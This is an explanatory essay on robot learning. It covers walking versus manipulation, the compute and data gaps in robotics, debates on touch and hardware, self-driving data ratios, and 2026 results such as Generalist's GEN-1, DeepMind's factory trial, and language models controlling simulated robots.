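Some physical skills take a robot very little practice. In 2022, researchers at Berkeley had a four-legged robot learn to walk from scratch in the real world in about 20 minutes, by updating its network many times for every step it took. A toddler needs months, though a foal would be a fairer comparison because four legs are easier to balance on than two. Legged robots have improved a lot since then. At a competition in Beijing in 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). The fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds.

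Manipulation, or handling objects, takes far more data. Understanding AI describes how the company Physical Intelligence tried to get a robot to do 15 household tasks, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, and succeeded with 10. To teach it to turn a sock inside out, people steered the robot through the task until they had 176 successful recordings, about eight hours of data. The trained robot succeeded 52% of the time. On almost all the tasks, it took four to ten times as long as a person.

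Walking is easier for robots to learn than handling objects, partly because, as a robotics executive told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently when gripped. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) explains in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that simulators are accurate enough for walking, flying and even backflips, but not for handling things, where an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass. A robot can therefore get years of walking practice in a simulator, but it needs real objects to practise using its hands. Walking shows that existing learning methods work well on some physical skills when practice is easy to get or the skill is simple enough.

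### Have robots had enough compute?

Robot models are trained with much less compute than language models. Epoch AI found that, as of August 2025, the largest manipulation models typically used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models of any kind. The gap wasn't closing, since training compute for both had grown by a factor of four or five a year since 2018.

Even the 1% figure overstates the compute used for robot training, because it includes all the compute used to train any language or image model whose parameters help control the robot. Of the ten models for which Epoch could separate out the robot training, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 used the most, at about 10^23 FLOP, and Grok 4's training took 5,000 times as much.

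A brain does 10^23 FLOP in about three years on the central estimate of its compute, and in 12 days on the high estimate. The strongest argument against the simple scale explanation is that AI training already uses more compute than a childhood. That argument applies to language models but not to robots, so nobody can yet rule out that robots learn slowly partly because their training uses too little compute.

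Epoch doubts that compute is what limits robotic manipulation. Many of the best manipulation models come from laboratories that also train much larger models, so they could have used more compute if it had seemed worthwhile. Epoch suggests that scarce data and hardware limits kept them from doing so. But a company's decision not to buy more compute reflects what it expected to gain, and it may not have tested that expectation. Robotics has little data and access to plenty of compute. The Slowrun entrants worked under the same conditions and cut the data they needed by a factor of ten or more. It is still unclear whether their methods would work on recordings of hands, but testing this would be fairly inexpensive.

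Epoch left out many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their compute. The gap may also have changed since then. The company Generalist says its 2026 model used more compute than its 2025 one but gives no number. Model sizes suggest that a large gap remains. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, September 2026) reports that most leading robot models have roughly 5 to 14 billion parameters. Leading language models have trillions.

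### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's name for the shortage of robot data comes from a calculation. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that go into a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced the movements, and this kind of data is rarer. People usually collect it by steering robots by remote control. The largest such dataset he knew of contained about one year of recordings, which many people collected in less than a year. At that rate, he says, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much data as ChatGPT has.

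Goldberg considers two shortcuts, simulation and internet video. Simulation has the problem of the dropped glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is very hard. Goldberg instead wants companies to use conventional engineering to make robots reliable at narrow jobs, and to collect data while the robots work. His company, Ambi Robotics, recorded 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He accepts Sutton's argument that general learning methods will eventually win, and disagrees only about how soon.

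The 100,000-year estimate was based on the assumption that data collection wouldn't speed up, but it did within months. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model trained on 270,000 hours (31 years) of recordings of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, and by April 2026 it had over 500,000 hours (57 years). Reaching 100,000 years of recordings would still take about 1,700 years at a constant 10,000 hours a week, or 11 years if the total doubled every year.

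The target of 100,000 years is also doubtful, since nobody needs that much practice to learn to clear a table. It is the amount of data that current methods used to learn language and images, so applying it to robots assumes that methods will keep needing as much data. A 17-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours, and Generalist's dataset is five times that. AI now has more hours of experience handling objects than any person, although people did the handling in those recordings.

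### What Generalist's data bought

Generalist found that as it enlarged the pretraining set, the error in predicting the next movement fell along a power law on all the tasks the company measured. Each tenfold increase in data removed about the same fraction of the remaining error. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving with the same data.

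The scale explanation predicts both findings. But the formula Generalist fitted has no term for an error that would remain with infinite data, so it can't show whether the error will stop falling before it reaches the human level. Another limitation is that the error measures how closely the model copies recorded movements, and a slightly wrong movement can be harmless in one place and break a glass in another.

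The 2026 model, GEN-1, provides a more practical measure. Its pretraining data came from people wearing inexpensive recording devices and included no robot data. Generalist then trained it on about one hour of robot data for each task, so the model had to adapt to the task and the robot's body at the same time.

| Task | Same design as GEN-0, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
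| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first and second columns is the clearest evidence here that pretraining on other people's movements helps, because only the pretraining changed. For GEN-1, Generalist added data, compute, better training methods and reinforcement learning all at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

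These are also short, repetitive jobs, and Generalist says that other tasks it tried didn't reach 99%. A robot in a home would have to handle things it hasn't encountered before. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI saw a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Whenever the warehouse stocked a new product, the company had to train the robot to pick it up.

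### Hands that can't feel

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, criticizes companies such as Figure and Tesla for wanting to teach robots to use their hands by showing a neural network videos of human hands. "Collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data," he writes (quoted in Robotics & Automation News, 2025). People depend on touch in their fingertips and a sense of force throughout the arm, which videos don't record.

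Brooks also argues, in reply to Sutton, that learning depends on human knowledge of what to record and in what form. Even in speech recognition, a famous success of learning everything from data, engineers prepare the sound before the network receives it by cutting it into short frames and splitting those into frequency bands. They knew how to do this because telephone companies had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. If Brooks is right, a better algorithm or more compute won't help a robot whose data includes no force measurements.

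Robot hands are also worse than human hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* mentions one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, but a well-known five-fingered robot hand can lift 4. Most working robots still have a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry.

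The main reply is that people can do a lot with the same robot hands when they control them remotely. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that a person can learn to steer almost any humanoid or robot arm remotely within hours. A reader of Inference Magazine makes the same point and recalls a video, probably at least ten years old, of a remotely operated robot folding sheets and clearing a table. Tesla's humanoids served drinks at a party in 2024, apparently with people steering them, so their hardware was good enough for the job but their software wasn't. Operators at the company Tau later cleaned a reporter's apartment in the same way.

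Operators usually get little or no sense of touch from the robot. They see roughly what a network would see and send roughly the commands it would send. If they succeed, the lack of touch can't be what stops the network from doing the task. For example, Physical Intelligence's operators turned a sock inside out 176 times with the same robot that later struggled with the list of tasks, although the article doesn't say how often they failed.

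But this reply is about performing a task, and Brooks is also talking about learning one. An operator who sees a wet glass can allow for it slipping because they have held glasses for years. A network trained only on video has never felt anything slip. So people could need touch to learn these skills in childhood, even if they can later manage without it. GEN-1 is some evidence against this if its recordings didn't include force, but Generalist doesn't specify whether they did. The people who wore Generalist's devices could feel what they were doing, and the company says this made their movements faster and more fluid than those of remote operators.

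Remote operation also helps show whether a robot is limited by its hardware or its software. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, estimates that robots trained by remote operation are precise to about 1 to 3 centimetres, and says that operators can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. That is enough for towels and T-shirts, but probably not for small buttons. If a person can do a job with bare hands but not through the robot, the robot's hardware is the limit. Most of the household chores in this dispute, though, seem to be ones that a person can do through the robot but the software can't, so the hardware isn't the obstacle.

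### Miles and hours

The same comparison is easier to make for driving, because a car's controls are simple and are the same for people and computers. A teenager learns to drive in 20 to 50 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles. Waymo's robotaxis have driven about 200 million miles on their own, according to the LessWrong post on sample efficiency, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software. At the same average speed, that is about 7 million hours of driving for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

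| What counts as the teenager's experience | Waymo's lead | Tesla's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of lessons | 330,000 times | 17 million times |
| 50 hours of lessons | 130,000 times | 6.7 million times |
| 100,000 waking hours since birth | 67 times | 3,300 times |

Patel says that self-driving car companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's earlier years. Tesla's total fits that range, but Waymo's real miles fall short of it. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and counting three billion of them would raise its ratio to about 1,000.

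All these ratios count every mile as training data, so they overstate how much data the networks have learned from. A company doesn't have to train on each of a million similar trips down the same motorway. It may want the miles mainly to find rare events. Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry in front of a car once in a million miles. A teenager who practises for 1,500 miles has about a 1 in 700 chance of seeing it, while Waymo's fleet would have seen it 200 times. If the teenager meets a falling mattress years later, he brakes because he knows how heavy objects move and what they do to a windscreen. The fleet's software doesn't have that knowledge, and recording many examples of rare events partly makes up for it.

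Companies need some of the miles to show that their cars are safe, rather than to train them. A company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars cause fewer than one per 100 million miles. Teenagers only have to pass a driving test, because regulators assume that a person who can park and merge also has ordinary human judgement, which they can't assume about a neural network.

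### The computer in the car

A self-driving car also has to carry its network with it. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each if it held nothing else. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the driver's brain is 3,000 to 5,000 times as large. The LessWrong post argues that this size gap is probably a dominant reason the fleets need so much data, since smaller networks need more data to reach the same error. It adds that the lack of a world model can't be the explanation, because Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside learned world models.

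The size limit probably explains less than that, because only the finished network has to fit in the car. A company could train a huge network in a data centre on a modest amount of driving, then train a small one to imitate it. Kim and colleagues used this method to pass most of an ensemble's gains to a single network an eighth of its size. If current methods could make the huge network learn from a few thousand hours of driving, companies could partly get around the car's memory limit. Some of the skill would surely be lost, since shrinking a network 3,000-fold is a much bigger step than shrinking it eightfold. The car's computer therefore limits how well the car can eventually drive more than it limits how much a company can learn from each mile.

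Robots have the same problem in a worse form. Chiam and colleagues explain that language model developers train the model first and then find hardware to run it, while robot developers have to start from the hardware. Robots can't wait for a slow answer, because their surroundings will have changed, and each one needs its own computer. A humanoid's battery holds only about 2 kilowatt-hours. One of Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, so it would empty that battery in about an hour and a half even if the robot stood still. Robots instead carry chips like the Jetson Thor, which uses 40 to 130 watts and has about a tenth of the computing power of a Blackwell B200. A brain uses less power than a Jetson Thor and doesn't need a network connection.

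One solution is to split the work between two models. A large model in a data centre can process the scene and plan a few times per second, while a small one on the robot adjusts the motors hundreds of times per second. In a test by Chiam and colleagues, one data-centre chip could serve seven robots in turn, but the test assumed a fast network connection and did not measure how well the robots would do their tasks. This arrangement suits a factory better than a car, because a car at 70 miles per hour travels three metres during a delay of a tenth of a second, and it has to keep driving through tunnels, where it can lose its connection.

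If Generalist's finding about model size holds more widely, the hardware has also affected how much robots learn from their data. Its 1-billion-parameter model gained little from extra recordings that the larger models could learn from. A developer who chose a small model to save power might have concluded that more data doesn't help.

### A childhood followed by driving lessons

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with a fleet's lifetime of data, since the teenager has also lived for years. He says a fairer comparison would give a general learning method the equivalent of 18 years of roaming around virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, followed by 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He believes no existing method would then drive competently. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, because it would have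 been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

This is a better argument than the one from 20 hours of lessons, because it gives the machine the same data as the person. Its weak point is the inference from nobody having done it. The experiment might simply cost too much, although Byrnes rejects that explanation. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a network with 100 trillion parameters that went once through a youth of 100 billion tokens, a figure within Patel's range for all the senses, would need

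6 × 10^14 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

or about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. A leading company could afford that. But if the network took in everything the optic nerves carry, at about 750,000 tokens per second, the total would be more than 300 times Grok 4's compute, and no company could. The answer depends on how coarsely one can divide up a child's view of the world without losing what makes it useful, and nobody knows that. A company would also need a strong reason to bet a whole training run on an untested idea when its existing approach already works.

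In reply to Byrnes, the post's author gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, the planning program from the Atari tests, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged program would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's car computer. Two years is about 17,500 hours, which is hundreds of times as long as a teenager's lessons but only about a sixth of the teenager's waking life. He also concedes that a few ideas are still missing, especially for training a world model that keeps learning and carries over to new places. He and Byrnes therefore disagree mainly about how exotic the missing ideas are and whether they will need a lot of compute.

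GEN-1 is the closest anyone has come to running Byrnes's experiment on physical skills. It was trained on a long record of human hand movements, then practised for an hour in a new body, and succeeded 99% of the time. But that record was five times as long as a teenager's waking life, almost all of it was relevant practice, and folding a box is much easier than driving through a city. Even so, before 2025 a sceptic could have made the same argument about hands that Byrnes makes about cars.

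### Robots in November 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot controlled by its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had succeeded 96% of the time on working production lines. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes the trial at two Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, where the robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. The head of Apptronik, which built the robot, said the models had improved a great deal with a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when moved into the factory.

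A 96% success rate is remarkable for handling loose parts on a working production line, but it still causes problems for a manufacturer. If the rate applies to each part, the robot will fill a tray of ten without a mistake only about 66% of the time. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, a DeepMind director said that closing the last 4% would be difficult. The model runs on cloud servers, so DeepMind accepts some delay in order to use a larger network.

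DeepMind also used its language model, Gemini 4 Argon, to turn a real scene into thousands of simulated ones for training, which could matter more than the 96%. The blogger ameliakmichael observes that better language models have so far done little for robots, because robot models use small language models to understand commands and recognise objects, and those are already good enough. But a language model that could build accurate simulations, or work out hand movements from existing video, would remove the need for much of the data Goldberg says is missing. Robots would then improve faster than we would expect from their own scaling trends.

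Language models can also control a robot directly, with almost no robot data. In the Artificial Analysis test with a simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks, as Laurente-Ticong reports. It had only five practice runs per task, after which it could keep notes, and the test rooms differed from the practice rooms. It got full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor belt. A separate program kept the robot balanced, so Astra didn't have to learn to stand. None of the nine models tested put any laundry into the washing machine. When the researchers gave them a breakable dish and told them it was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

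Another test from the same month shows how much of the difficulty comes from controlling a body. In Robots' Last Exam, nine models had to complete 16 whole jobs, such as preparing a drink in a simulated café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that when the models controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of the jobs and Astra finished one. When they had to control a simulated robot with two jointed arms, no model finished any. The jobs and models were the same, so the difference comes from having to work out how to get the arms into position. The length of the jobs was also a problem, as Fable 5.2 succeeded at 46 of 80 separate short tasks, each with everything already in place.

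GPT-6 Astra briefly beat all the models trained specifically for robots on a simulated benchmark called RoboDojo, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. It excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones such as putting tubes in a rack. The specialised models were better at the tubes but worse whenever a task depended on what things meant. The ranking could have changed if a few more of the 42 tasks had required precision.
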